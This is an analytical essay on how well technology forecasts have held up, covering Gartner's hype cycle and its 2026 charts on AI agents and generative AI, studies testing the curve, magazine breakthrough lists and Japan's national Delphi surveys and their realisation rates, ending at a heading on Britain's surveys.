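In Gartner's 2003 methodology, Linden and Fenn call the hype cycle a useful educational tool, but say that organisations setting their own priorities do better with methods that explicitly rate opportunities against each other, such as technology scorecards and radar screens. A scorecard rates every candidate on the same criteria, such as benefit, cost and risk, while a radar screen usually places the most pressing candidates closest to the centre.

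A technology's position on the hype cycle doesn't show whether it deserves research funding, even though the chart looks like a ranking with the technologies furthest to the right ahead. Suppose a funder is comparing a battery coating at the peak with grid-control software on the slope. The chart suggests that the software is closer to wide use, but it doesn't show what each project would achieve for the money or whether somebody else is already paying for it, which the funder needs to know.

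In their 2008 book, Fenn and her colleague Mark Raskino treat tracking and ranking as separate steps in adopting innovations. Davidson lists their six steps as scope, track, rank, evaluate, evangelise and transfer. The hype cycle belongs to the tracking step.

Linden and Fenn find the chart most useful for explaining why planners' recommendations differ from what managers read in the press. At the peak, planners can advise waiting unless the technology is strategically important. In the trough, they can suggest another look, because better products may have appeared since reporters lost interest. A research funder might use the same argument to defend a good programme when press coverage is bad.

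Fenn and Raskino use two British supermarkets, Safeway and Tesco, to show the danger of giving up too soon. Both introduced loyalty cards. Safeway made little use of the customer data and dropped its scheme. A smaller competitor later bought the company. Tesco used the data to change its prices and stock, and grew into one of the world's largest retailers. The story illustrates the mistake well, but a hand-picked example is weak evidence for the chart.

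### Whether the exceptions leave anything to test

Linden and Fenn describe the pattern of excitement and disillusionment as inevitable, but they also allow for many exceptions.

| What happens to the technology | Example from 2003 |
|---|---|
| It skips the peak and trough | Text messaging |
| It becomes a feature of other products | Push technology, which sends updates without a request |
| It splits into separate technologies | Grid computing, into commercial and scientific grids |
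| It merges with another | Machine learning and statistical regression, into data mining |
| It goes through excitement and disappointment repeatedly (a "phoenix") | Artificial intelligence |
| It works, but too few people want it (a "ghost") | Video on demand |
| A competitor replaces it | Analogue high-definition television |
| It survives only in a niche | Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists |

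Each of these things does happen to technologies, but together they cover nearly every possible history, so it is hard to describe one that would count against the model. For example, Linden and Fenn called video on demand a ghost, and Netflix began streaming films four years later. But they had also said that ghosts either become obsolete or re-emerge, so the label was compatible with both success and failure.

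Exceptions are less of a problem if analysts identify them in advance, as the "obsolete before plateau" symbol allows. Design News noted that Gartner had not given it to any of the emerging technologies on the 2018 chart. Even if each of the 35 independently had a 95% chance of reaching the plateau, there would be only a 17% chance that all of them would make it. Gartner would still be consistent in leaving the symbol off all 35, because success would be the best single guess for each. But readers can't tell from the symbols whether Gartner expects one or two failures or ten, as they could if it gave probabilities.

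Gerard objects that the curve always ends in recovery. When supporters of a struggling technology have the least evidence that it will succeed, they can point to the trough and claim that success comes next. Blockchain advocates have done this for years. Gartner says in its 2026 summary that some innovations "fall off along the way", but it doesn't say how many. Readers who don't know how often that happens can't treat a technology's place in the trough as a reason to expect it to recover.

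The weaker claim that most technologies follow the curve can be tested. Researchers would need to choose a sample of technologies before knowing the outcomes, then measure both attention and adoption over time. A single chart cannot test this claim because the analysts who draw it have already assumed the curve's shape.

### How the chart affects the market it describes

Fenn calls the hype cycle a mirror held up to reality, but Pollock and Williams argue that it also changes that reality. One analyst told them that vendors sometimes adjust their plans to suit the chart, and another had worked with large American banks that used hype cycles to decide how to spend their innovation budgets. A client once complained of buying a technology early because Gartner had expected it to advance, but the technology then languished. When Gartner dropped "big data" from a chart, commentators wondered whether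 the field was in trouble.

Much of this evidence consists of analysts' recollections, and analysts have some incentive to believe their work is influential. Pollock and Williams acknowledge that they had little contact with the companies that buy technology. Still, if even a few large buyers follow the chart, a technology's placement on it can help make the forecast come true. A planner who sees investors move into a field after Gartner has promoted it should not count their interest as independent confirmation.

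Vendors sometimes dispute a placement. The Cloud Industry Forum, a British trade body, objected when Gartner put cloud computing in the trough. Its representative complained in Data Centre Solutions' *CIF lambasts Gartner over Hype Cycle* that the chart treated cloud computing as one thing and gave little idea of how widely British companies had accepted it. The forum had an obvious interest in a better position, but its first point is sound. Online storage and a bank's core accounting system could both run in the cloud but may mature at different rates.

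Gartner has commercial interests too. It reserves most hype cycle research for paying clients, who expect new editions. *Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a later chapter of *After Hype*, traces how the chart changed from a warning to buyers into one of Gartner's main products, which encourages companies to time their investments well. Vendors also use the charts in their marketing. For example, the software company Hyland offers a free copy on its page *2026 Gartner Hype Cycle for Agentic AI*, where it advertises that 42% of organisations plan to deploy AI agents within a year. Fosdick, an industry analyst, wrote that a flashy talk about trends pays better than a solid one about technology people already use.

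Gartner replies that it produces its research without influence from any third party and that its analysts can draw on more than 23,000 vendor briefings and 510,000 client interactions. Linden and Fenn present the chart as a snapshot of relative maturity, a modest claim that experienced analysts may well be able to support. Gartner claims more in its marketing. On the same 2026 page, it promises an "objective map" but says in the small print that its publications consist of opinions, which readers should not take as statements of fact. Planners would do better to treat a technology's placement on the chart as an opinion too.

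### Reading the 2026 charts on AI

In October 2026 Gartner (2026) published a summary of its new hype cycle for AI. Much of it concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. An earlier page, Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*, covers a separate chart for agents and places agentic AI as a whole at the peak of inflated expectations. The two pages contain several kinds of statement, which a planner should separate before using any of them.

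| Statement | Kind | What a reader needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents | Measurement | Who answered the survey, when, and what "deployed" meant |
| More than 60% expect to do so within two years | Measurement of intentions | The same question, asked again two years later |
| More than 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027 | Forecast | A list of projects and a definition of "cancelled" |
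| Agentic AI is at the peak | Judgement | A definition of the peak, which Gartner does not give in numbers |

The first two figures come from Gartner's 2026 survey of chief information officers and technology executives. The 17% is labelled "today" in the October summary but had already appeared on the earlier page, so it was probably some months old. Growth from 17% to 60% in two years, as the intentions imply, would require a *k* of about 1 per year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, which is twice the speed in the earlier examples.

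The cancellation forecast has a date and a number, but it is unclear which projects count and what qualifies as a cancellation. Including projects that start in late 2027 would lower the share canceled, because many of them will have had no time to fail. A company that replaces one agent with another might report either a cancellation or an upgrade. Gartner would need to settle both points before the end of 2027 for anyone to score the forecast fairly.

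Gartner's placement of agents at the peak is hard to reconcile with the 2003 indicators. Linden and Fenn wrote that there is almost no adoption at the peak and less than 5% in the trough, so 17% would put agents well up the slope. One explanation is that most deployments are small. Gartner says they are narrowly scoped and that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most business uses. Another is that analysts now give more weight to expectations than the old thresholds imply. Either way, a planner can't work out the adoption rate from a technology's position on the curve.

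A planner could make the placement checkable by starting from the word "inflated", which implies that organisations expect more than they will get. Since over 60% of them expect to have agents within two years, the planner might write: "In the 2028 edition of the same survey, fewer than 45% of organisations will report having deployed AI agents (probability 70%)." The threshold is well below 60% so that a narrow miss doesn't count as inflated expectations. The probability is the planner's own, because Gartner doesn't provide one. If Gartner changes the question, the planner should drop the claim rather than reinterpret it.

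Another planner could reasonably translate the same placement into the claim that nearly every organisation will deploy agents and then find them disappointing. Testing that claim would require asking about results, such as what share of users say their agents saved as much money as they had expected. The two claims could easily turn out differently, and the original placement would seem right if either came true.

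Gartner's descriptions of what is holding agents back may help a research planner more than their position on the curve. In its October summary, Gartner singles out AI observability, meaning tools that detect failures with no visible error, such as a plausible but wrong answer. It calls the market for these tools immature and fragmented. A funder could turn this into a research question by asking how many such failures a monitor can catch in a realistic task, and how many false alarms it raises for each one it catches.

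## How well hype cycles have predicted what happened

People who say that the hype cycle works may mean that expectations of new technologies usually rise, collapse and partly recover, that Gartner's analysts place technologies correctly on the curve, or that technologies reach the plateau when Gartner says they will. Any of these claims could be true without the others. For example, expectations might follow the curve every time even if analysts regularly mistook the peak for the slope.

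| Claim | What a fair test needs | Main evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Expectations follow the curve | Attention measured over many years, for technologies chosen in advance | Studies of press coverage, patents and internet searches |
| Gartner's positions are right | A separate measure of expectations or adoption from the year of the chart | Comparisons for single technologies, such as generative AI |
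| The times to the plateau are right | Old forecasts, and adoption figures for the years when they fell due | Mostly indirect, from how fast technologies move across the charts |

### Following the charts from 2000 to 2016

In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), venture capitalist Michael Mullany traced each technology in Gartner's 2000 to 2016 hype cycles for emerging technologies from one year's chart to the next. He wrote the review after a quick search for an existing one turned up nothing useful.

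Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the predictions had held up "Not that well." The charts named more than 200 technologies, and over 50 appeared for just one year. Only a handful, such as cloud computing and 3D printing, appeared early and then moved roughly as the model predicts, from the trigger to wide use.

Mullany also found that the charts had largely missed several important technologies, including open-source software, NoSQL databases (which store data without fixed tables) and virtualisation software (which lets one ordinary server do the work of several). VMware sells virtualisation software, so he was well placed to notice that gap. A reviewer from another industry would probably have noticed different gaps.

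Few technologies completed the hype cycle in Mullany's count, partly because he stopped counting before the later ones had time to finish. At Gartner's normal speed of five to eight years, a technology that first appeared in 2012 would reach the plateau between 2017 and 2020, after his last chart. Only technologies that appeared by about 2008 had a full eight years to finish. Excluding later technologies, or at least reporting them separately, would give a fairer completion rate.

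The 50 technologies that appeared only once are also hard to interpret, because Gartner drops successful technologies as well as failures. Names also change. Mullany noticed that brain-computer interfaces also appeared as human augmentation, and anyone who missed such a link would count one long-lived technology as two short-lived ones. Even if many of the 50 later succeeded, a planner relying on the charts could not have followed their progress.

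Mullany complains that some technologies keep receding into the future, and Boing Boing's *Why tech predictors are so terrible at the job* (2017) quotes his examples, which include quantum computing. Gartner correctly forecast in 2000 that quantum computing was more than a decade away, and Mullany thought in 2016 that it probably still was. Repeated forecasts of "more than ten years" may therefore be good advice. Speech recognition is a better example of a miss, because it looked almost ready on the first hype cycle in 1995 and took decades longer to mature.

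Mullany concluded that the median technology does not obey the hype cycle. He thinks people believe in the pattern because they unconsciously embellish their memories of old predictions and because successful technologies are easier to remember than failures. Gerard, who quotes this conclusion, adds that smartphones appeared on the slope in 2006 without having been at the peak. Smartphones may have skipped the excitement, or Gartner may have added them late.

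Lee Rainie, who directed technology research at the Pew Research Center, has a more favourable view. He said Gartner's judgements about adoption often match those of other elite observers, even though the hype cycle is not specifically based on data. This agreement is some evidence that the analysts are well informed, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the other observers may talk to the same companies or read Gartner's charts.

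### Why "a fifth complete the cycle" does not mean that a fifth succeed

The Economist extended Mullany's work in an August 2024 article called *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide adoption, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never rise again.

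A technology can succeed without completing the cycle, so the first figure is not a success rate for technologies. Text messaging, for example, became popular without a crash in expectations, so it would count as a failure for the model.

Suppose The Economist's two estimates apply to the same 100 technologies, and that every technology that climbs out of the trough becomes widely used. The 20 that complete the cycle are then 40% of those that enter the trough, so 50 enter it (20 / 0.4 = 50) and 30 stay there. The other 50 never crash. Some of these spread steadily and others attract little interest and disappear, but the two estimates do not determine how many fall into each group.

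| Successes among the 50 that avoid the trough | Success rate for all 100 | What being in the trough suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | Better prospects than average |
| 20 | 40% | Nothing either way |
| 35 | 55% | Worse prospects than average |

The overall success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, so a planner can't tell from these estimates whether being in the trough is a good or bad sign. But by these estimates, a technology in the trough has at most about a 40% chance of recovering, which is evidence against the common assumption that recovery comes next.

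Dahlen (2025), in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line*, writes that only 31% of technologies at the peak ever reach mainstream adoption, and that those that do take more than seven years on average. The 31% figure is roughly compatible with The Economist's estimate, but Dahlen gives no sample or method. It is also hard to interpret because, if adoption usually takes that long, a technology that peaked in 2020 should not count as a failure in 2025, and Dahlen doesn't say how he treated such cases.

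### Energy technologies and the 22-year cycle

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, tested whether technologies move through Gartner's charts as fast as Gartner says they do. The 46 energy technologies they followed from 2003 to 2009 advanced by an average of 0.23 stages a year. At that rate, a technology would take about 22 years to pass through all five stages (5 / 0.23 = 21.7). To finish in the five to eight years Gartner describes as typical, it would have to advance between 0.63 and 1 stage a year, roughly three to four times as fast.

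The size of the gap depends on what counts as finishing the cycle. The hype cycle ends when a technology enters the plateau, so a technology that starts at the trigger needs only four moves, which would take about 17 years at the same speed. Energy technologies also develop slowly, and 17 years is within the one or two decades that Linden and Fenn allowed for the slowest technologies, while 22 years is slightly above that range.

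In The Irish Times' *Charting innovations’ path along the ‘Hype Cycle’*, the Gartner analyst Mark Raskino gives an even longer estimate, saying that hype cycles can last from 10 to 30 years. His example is customer relationship management, a way of using records about customers to keep their business, which took about 20 years. Dedehayir and Steinert's result fits Raskino's range, but so would almost any slow technology. Their result mainly shows that a planner shouldn't apply the five-to-eight-year figure to energy.

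The 22-year figure is an extrapolation, because the study covered only seven annual charts. Over the six year-to-year changes in those charts, a technology moving at the average speed would advance about 1.4 stages. The calculation also assumes that technologies move through every stage at the same speed. If the trough lasts much longer than the peak, the estimate depends on which stages the 46 technologies happened to be in.

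Technologies that leave the charts can also distort the average. Suppose two technologies move one stage a year and leave after three yearly changes, while eight others move 0.1 stages a year and stay for all six. The average speed of the ten technologies is 0.28 stages a year, which implies 18 years to move five stages. If a researcher instead pools all the yearly changes, each slow technology contributes six and each fast one only three, so the average falls to 0.2 and the implied time rises to 25 years. Neither time is right for any of the ten, since the fast pair would take five years and the others 50.

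The bias can also go the other way. Gartner may drop technologies that have stopped progressing, and averaging only the more successful ones that remain would give too high a figure. Speed can't be measured for a technology that appears only once, so the calculation can miss both sudden successes and quick failures.

Dedehayir and Steinert measured how fast Gartner's analysts moved technologies along the hype cycle, which may differ from how fast people adopted them. Solar panels, for example, could spread quickly while their position on the curve barely changed. The study is therefore good evidence that Gartner's placements didn't match its usual timetable. To find out which was wrong, someone would have to compare both with adoption figures.

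### Whether attention follows the curve

Researchers can test the shape of the curve without relying on Gartner's placements by measuring attention directly. Dedehayir and Steinert also reviewed 23 patterns published by other researchers, who had described nine of them as hype cycles, but Dedehayir and Steinert accepted only four.

The disagreement over the other five shows how loosely people can apply the term. A rise and fall in press coverage shows hype, but a hype cycle also requires a recovery. Someone must decide how large that recovery has to be, or an ordinary fad would count as evidence for the model.

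Four out of 23 is 17%, which is close to The Economist's figure of one fifth, but the similarity is probably a coincidence. Researchers who study hype are likely to choose technologies that have already had plenty of it, so the 23 patterns are not a representative sample. In addition, The Economist counted technologies that reached wide adoption, whereas press coverage of a technology can recover without many people buying it.

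Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, found that academic work had done little beyond confirming that hype exists. Most studies used patents, media coverage or searches as a stand-in for expectations, and these can easily give different results for the same technology. Early adopters tend to read technical publications, while later adopters follow the mainstream press, so specialists may lose interest before most people have heard of the technology. The vertical axis of Gartner's hype cycle has stood for both expectations and visibility, so it doesn't show which measure to use.

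A study of Dutch biofuels by Alkemade and Suurs (2012), which Shi and Herniman describe, measured expectations more directly. The researchers collected several thousand public statements made between 2000 and 2008 and recorded whether each was positive or negative, how specific it was, its time frame and who made it. All three technologies they studied showed signs of a hype cycle. For natural gas and hydrogen, the number of specific or short-term claims rose and fell sharply at first, then reached a stable high level several years later.

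This is better evidence for the curve than a count of headlines, because headlines can be about failures as well as promises. But it covers only three technologies in one country, and optimistic statements outnumbered pessimistic ones overall. It also can't show whether a recovery in expectations leads to adoption. Shi and Herniman point out that an ordinary S-curve has little or no predictive power before adoption begins. A reliable measure of expectations would therefore be useful to planners, even if Gartner's chart is a poor one.

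Dedehayir and Steinert suggest looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop, without assuming that every technology has all three. A planner could look for these by plotting adoption and press coverage separately. Disappointment in the press may matter little if adoption keeps rising, but if adoption is falling too, the technology may be failing.

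### What Gartner wrote about AI and what happened

In 2003 Linden and Fenn wrote that many slow technologies, such as biometrics, artificial intelligence and video on demand, "seem to be perpetually emerging". This was a fair description of their history, but all three later became ordinary. People unlock their phones with a fingerprint or a face, watch films over the internet and use AI at work. Their long series of disappointments was a poor guide to whether they would eventually succeed.

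AI is hard to fit to a single hype cycle because the name covers so many techniques. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe its history as many overlapping cycles. Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, caused great excitement in the 1990s. A 1996 review warned that an information business that didn't invest in them might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". In 1999 the same writer co-wrote an article saying that expectations had been too high. Agents became fashionable again with web services, and again with current AI models.

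Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also compared published drawings of AI's booms and slumps, rescaling each so that its highest point was +10 and its lowest was −10. The drawings mostly show 1995 to 2010 as a slump, and none includes software agents or the Semantic Web, a project to make web pages understandable to machines. Yet research on these subjects boomed between 2000 and 2010. Someone who counted them as AI would draw a peak where the other drawings show a slump. The rescaling also hides how large each boom was, because every drawing reaches +10.

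Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and other content, is a narrower test. According to Goldman's *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (2024), the term had appeared in a Gartner hype cycle by 2020. Gartner put it at the peak in 2023, according to Pragmatic Coders' *We analyzed 4 years of Gartner’s AI hype*. By August 2024, Goldman was describing a painful but healthy loss of enthusiasm.

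The Economist published its count that same month and doubted whether AI would make a comeback, because few technologies complete the cycle. It also cited a US Census Bureau survey in which only 4.8% of companies used AI to produce goods and services, down from 5.4% earlier in the year. This was a reasonable warning that recovery wasn't guaranteed, but if 40% of technologies recover from the trough, a recovery is hardly surprising. The average also gives a product with a few trial customers the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users.

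Gartner placed generative AI in the trough in 2025 and expected it to reach the plateau in about two to five years, as reported in JikGuard's *Gen AI disillusionment looms, according to Gartner's 2025 Hype Cycle report*. BigDATAwire reported Gartner's finding that companies had spent an average of about $1.9 million on generative AI in 2024, yet fewer than 30% of AI leaders thought their chief executives were satisfied with the results. This disappointment fits the description of a trough, although the survey is an imperfect measure because it asked AI leaders to judge someone else's opinion.

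Generative AI's adoption did not fit the hype cycle. The Financial Times' *Generative AI’s rapid journey through the ‘hype cycle’* noted that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users while generative AI was sliding into the trough. That is about 10% of the world's population for one product, whereas Linden and Fenn had put adoption in the trough at under 5%.

The 2026 chart for generative AI is even harder to reconcile with the old definitions. Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, reported that Gartner had placed none of the chart's 30 technologies at the plateau. Applications such as coding assistants were on the slope. Yet more than half of the target markets had adopted foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most of these applications run. By the 2003 threshold of about 30%, foundation models should already have passed the end of the curve. Gartner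 may now require proof of practical benefits, or it may count limited use as adoption.

Much of the apparent conflict over AI adoption comes from different questions.

| Figure | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| More than 800 million a week (2025) | People who use ChatGPT | Whether they use it for work |
| More than half (2026) | Target markets that have adopted foundation models | How much they use them |
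| 22% (2026) | Organisations that have scaled AI across several business units or taken an "AI-first" approach | Heavy use within a single unit |
| 17% (2026) | Organisations that have deployed AI agents | Every other kind of AI |
| 4.8% (2024) | US companies that use AI to produce goods and services | Use in other business functions |

The 22% comes from a Gartner survey, which also found that about 11% of organisations did not know what their function had spent on AI in 2025. Those organisations' estimates of AI's financial return are likely to be unreliable.

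Changes in survey wording can also make adoption appear to jump. In late 2025 the Census Bureau widened its question from AI used in producing goods or services to AI used in any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot only for bookkeeping could reasonably answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Some of any increase from The Economist's 4.8% to later results may therefore come from the new question rather than growth in use.

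AI kept getting more capable while Gartner had generative AI in the trough. In October 2026 Gartner wrote that concerns had moved from what models could do to whether applications were reliable and worth the money. The disappointment was mostly about what companies were getting for their spending, so a planner who took the trough to mean that the technology was stalling would have been badly wrong.

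Gartner's record on generative AI is mixed. The sequence of excitement and disappointment looks right, and the spread of applications by 2026 counts against The Economist's doubts about a comeback. However, adoption levels do not match the technology's positions on the curve. Gartner's 2025 estimate that generative AI would reach the plateau in two to five years cannot be judged yet, because that means 2027 to 2030. Anyone checking it then will have to choose between the old 30% threshold and whatever Gartner now means by the plateau.

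Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) predicts that at least half of generative AI projects will go over budget through 2028. Software projects often ran over budget before generative AI existed, so if the forecast comes true, a planner would need to compare the rate with that of other software projects of similar size before concluding that generative AI caused the overruns.

### Magazine lists of breakthrough technologies

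Lists of promising technologies in magazines are harder to score than hype cycles because they usually don't place technologies on a curve or estimate when they will mature. MIT Technology Review's 2001 list of ten technologies included data mining, biometrics, natural language processing (software that handles human language) and brain-machine interfaces.

Data mining and biometrics became routine. Natural language processing first improved search and translation, and chatbots later brought it to a far larger audience. Few people have a brain-machine interface. The list set no deadline, so its score depends on when someone checks it. Natural language processing might have seemed a modest success in 2010, but would probably be judged the best choice on the list in 2026.

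Biometrics appeared on the magazine's list two years before Gartner called it perpetually emerging. The magazine's choice now looks better than Gartner's, but the magazine had not said when biometrics would spread, so its editors could have been right about the importance and badly wrong about the timing. To score a new list, a planner should write down a level of use for each technology and a date for reaching it before the results are known. The planner can also ask a few specialists for their own ten choices at the same time. If their choices do just as well, the magazine's list has added little to what the planner could have learned by asking them.

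## Asking experts when a technology will arrive

A national Delphi survey asks thousands of specialists about hundreds of technologies, whereas Gartner's analysts and magazine editors pick a few dozen and judge them largely among themselves. The survey also publishes the year each technology is expected to arrive, so anyone can check the forecasts later. Japan has the longest record of such surveys.

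### How Japan runs its survey

The work starts with collecting possible topics. For the eleventh survey, from 2019, 文部科学省, Japan's science ministry, lists sources including 923 topics from the previous survey, 895 research areas from a map of scientific papers, and 233 signals from a horizon scan, a systematic search for early signs of little-noticed developments. Expert panels in seven fields, with 74 members in all, then wrote and selected 702 topics.

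The panels have to word each topic so that someone can later tell whether it has happened. A Japanese topic usually ends with a stage: explaining a mechanism, developing a technique, practical use or widespread use. Changing the stage can move the expected date by many years. Numbers also help. One topic in the 1992 survey was an average five-year survival rate above 70% for all cancers, which a statistician can check. Another was that better verification would lead to the rapid development of large software and "the elimination of errors". Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether that has happened.

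The core respondents belong to a standing network of experts appointed by NISTEP, the ministry's policy institute. Panel members also recommend organisations whose staff or members could take part. In the eleventh survey, 6,697 people answered the first round and 5,352 the second, according to NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019). For the twelfth, NISTEP ran the first round in June and July 2024 and planned the second for August and September. The second round was limited to people who had answered the first, and it repeated the same questions.

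Since the eighth survey, in 2005, experts have given separate dates for when a technology will work and when society will use it, as 未来工学研究所's *科学技術の中長期発展に係る俯瞰的予測調査* (2012) explains. 未来工学研究所, the Institute for Future Technology, is a Tokyo think tank that has helped run several of the surveys. The two dates can be far apart. In the ninth survey, experts expected a drug that stops cancer from spreading to exist by 2023 but to reach general clinical use only by 2032. A planner who quotes a date from the survey should note which of the two dates it is.

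### A worked example with ten experts

Suppose a survey in 2027 asks ten experts when at least three manufacturers will sell solar panels that contain perovskite and carry a 25-year warranty. The question is about a warranty because anyone can look one up, but nobody could confirm a 25-year lifetime until 25 years after installation.

| Round | Answers, from earliest to latest | Median | Middle half |
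|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2034, 2036, 2038, 2041, 2045, 2052 | 2035 | 2031 to 2041 |
| Second | 2031, 2032, 2033, 2034, 2035, 2035, 2036, 2038, 2040, 2052 | 2035 | 2033 to 2038 |

With ten answers in date order, the median is halfway between the fifth and sixth, and the middle half runs from the third to the eighth. After the experts see the first results, nine of them move closer to the median, and the middle half shrinks from ten years to five. Some may have moved because they realised they had overlooked an obstacle, and others because they assumed the majority knew better, but the numbers don't show which.

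The narrower range also does not mean that the forecast has improved. If the panels go on sale in 2040, that date will fall within the middle half of the first-round estimates but outside the middle half of the second-round ones. The tenth expert, who stuck to 2052, may know of a fault that the others have never studied, so the organisers should ask for the reasons behind unusual answers.

The middle half shows only how much the experts' best guesses differ, though it is easy to mistake for a range with a 50% chance of containing the true date. If all ten experts had answered 2035, its width would be zero, even if each of them thought the date could easily be wrong by ten years.

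Organisers must also decide how to count experts who think something will never happen. If two more experts had answered "never" in the first round, leaving them out would keep the median at 2035, while counting them as later than every date would move it to 2037. A planner should therefore check the share of "never" answers as well as the median.

### How the answers reach research policy

NISTEP designs its surveys partly to inform the Japanese government's five-year plan for science and technology. In December 2018, NISTEP presented its plans for the eleventh survey to one of the science ministry's advisory committees, in *科学技術予測調査の実施について* (2018). Research funders can also consult the survey results when they set goals for new programmes.

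NISTEP published the twelfth survey's Delphi results in May 2025 and the full report in March 2026, just before the next five-year plan was due to start. Those drafting the plan could therefore have used the experts' answers, but the full report came too late to shape most of their work. Other ministries use the survey too. The internal affairs ministry's *今後のテクノロジーの進展の見通し* reproduces NISTEP's slides as an outlook for technology. This shows that officials find the survey convenient, but not that it has changed any budgets.

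The questions about obstacles can help governments judge their own policies. Kobayashi and Hasegawa (2004) compared what experts said was needed for 37 information and communication topics in the sixth and seventh surveys. The answers suggested that the government's second plan had been less successful at funding research than at increasing the number of researchers. The study was preliminary, and experts rarely think their field has enough money, but a change in their answers between two surveys is more informative than the answers to one.

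The importance ratings influence priorities more directly. More than 4,700 experts took part in the twelfth survey's Delphi, according to 客観日本's *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (2026), an article on a Japanese science news site. The experts rated reusing more of the materials in battery manufacturing highest, at 1.95 on a scale from 0 to 2. The next four were managing urban floods from sudden downpours, detecting when a river embankment is about to fail, protecting control systems from intruders, and forecasting weather and disaster risks in more detail.

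Of these five, only protection from intruders was in the top ten in 2021. Ratings can change quickly after a crisis. An ultralight sensor to detect infections scored 1.00 in 2019, before the pandemic, and 1.44 in 2021. The experts may have been right to change their minds, but a planner funding ten-year projects should check whether a topic also rated highly before the latest emergency. Ranks are safer to compare between surveys than scores, because the top score rose from 1.57 in 2021 to 1.95 in the latest survey, which used a different list of topics and different respondents.

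### What happened to the early topics

NISTEP has asked panels of experts to sort old survey topics into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. Yokoo's *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (2011) reports that about 70% of the topics from the first five surveys, published between 1971 and 1992, had come about at least partly by the end of 2009. A later review for NISTEP (未来工学研究所, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査*, 2023) covered 1,596 topics from the fifth to the seventh surveys and also found a rate of about 70%. Its reviewers searched press releases and news reports for evidence, sent doubtful cases to NISTEP's expert network, and had experienced foresight specialists make the final decisions. The only topics they included from the fifth survey were 147 that earlier reviewers had judged unrealised, which probably lowered the overall rate a little.

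Much of the 70% consists of partial successes. 未来工学研究所's *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査* (2011) gives the status of each survey's topics roughly 20 years later.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (1971) | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| Second (1977) | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| Third (1982) | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| Fourth (1987) | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| Fifth (1992) | 10% | 58% | 32% |

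If partial successes count, the fifth survey did slightly better than the first, with 68% against 64%. If they don't, its rate was only about a third of the first survey's. This may not mean that Japan's experts got worse at forecasting, because the topics also changed, and an institute could raise its score by asking about easier things. About 24% of the topics in the first survey were short-term forecasts, compared with under 2% in the fifth. The share about widespread use rose from 19% to 27%, and reviewers often call such topics partly realised because it is hard to say how much use is enough.

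"Partly" can also cover very different outcomes. The later review used it when some items in a topic had happened and others had not, or when the topic was unclearly defined and something like it had happened to some extent. A planner who needs the complete technology should use the figures for full realisation.

The results also vary by field. Yokoo found high rates of at least partial realisation for topics close to daily life, such as health, security and the environment. Information and communications technology had the highest rate of full realisation, while transport and energy had low rates of both. Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall and accounted for more than 75% of failures in medicine. Cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport and space.

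In communications, a technology often failed because another met the same need first. In 1992, experts expected an ISDN network, a digital form of the telephone network, to connect almost every country by 2004, but the internet made it unnecessary. The experts were right that people would want to exchange data across borders but wrong about the equipment. Their forecast was useful for a planner deciding which needs to serve, but it could have been expensive for one deciding whether to fund ISDN research.

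### Arriving eventually and arriving on time

Neither review measured how often the experts got the date right. Yokoo explains that NISTEP did not compare predicted and actual years because it was sometimes hard to say exactly when a topic had been realised. A technology expected in 1980 would therefore count as a success in 2009 even if it had arrived in 2005.

Suppose experts expect 100 technologies to arrive by 2010. If 25 arrive by then and another 45 by 2025, a review in 2025 will report that 70% came about, although only 25% arrived on time. The share that arrived on time in Japan could be higher or lower than 25%, but nobody can work it out from the 70%.

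Experts in the 1992 survey expected a storage device that could write more than a gigabyte per second to be in practical use by 2004. The reviewers still counted it as unrealised in 2009, but many ordinary laptops have one today. The planner would want to know both that the forecast was right about the technology and that it was wrong about the date.

About 20% to 30% of the topics that experts expected to take more than 20 years were at least partly realised within that time. In the life sciences, experts in 1992 expected 46 topics to be realised after 2010, but the reviewers judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came early.

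This suggests that planners should be less confident in distant dates for biology than for energy, but the evidence counts some partly realised topics as realised. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that arrived more than five years earlier than predicted, including space tourism around the earth and artificial intelligence that mimics how the brain thinks. All 13 were only partly realised, so none would count as early if topics had to be fully realised.

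Cloning is a clearer example. In the sixth survey, experts expected scientists to clone livestock from ordinary body cells by 2015. Shortly after they answered, in February 1997, researchers announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Yokoo blames the miss on using a median, which hides the views of the few people who expect a breakthrough soon. A planner could have learned more from the earliest predicted dates and the reasons for them.

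Other topics kept receding.

| Survey | Expected year for preventing the spread of cancer | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| Second (1977) | 1993 | 16 |
| Third (1982) | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| Fourth (1987) | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| Fifth (1992) | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |

Three of the surveys have two dates because the topic appeared under both medicine and life science. The two groups of respondents differed by three or four years each time, so a gap of that size between two technologies may reflect only who answered. More seriously, over 15 years of surveys, the forecast date was always at least 15 years away. Readers of a new forecast should look up the same topic in earlier surveys. If the date has moved back each time, the panel has probably been underestimating the same problem, and it may be worth funding research on why earlier approaches failed.

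### Britain's shorter series

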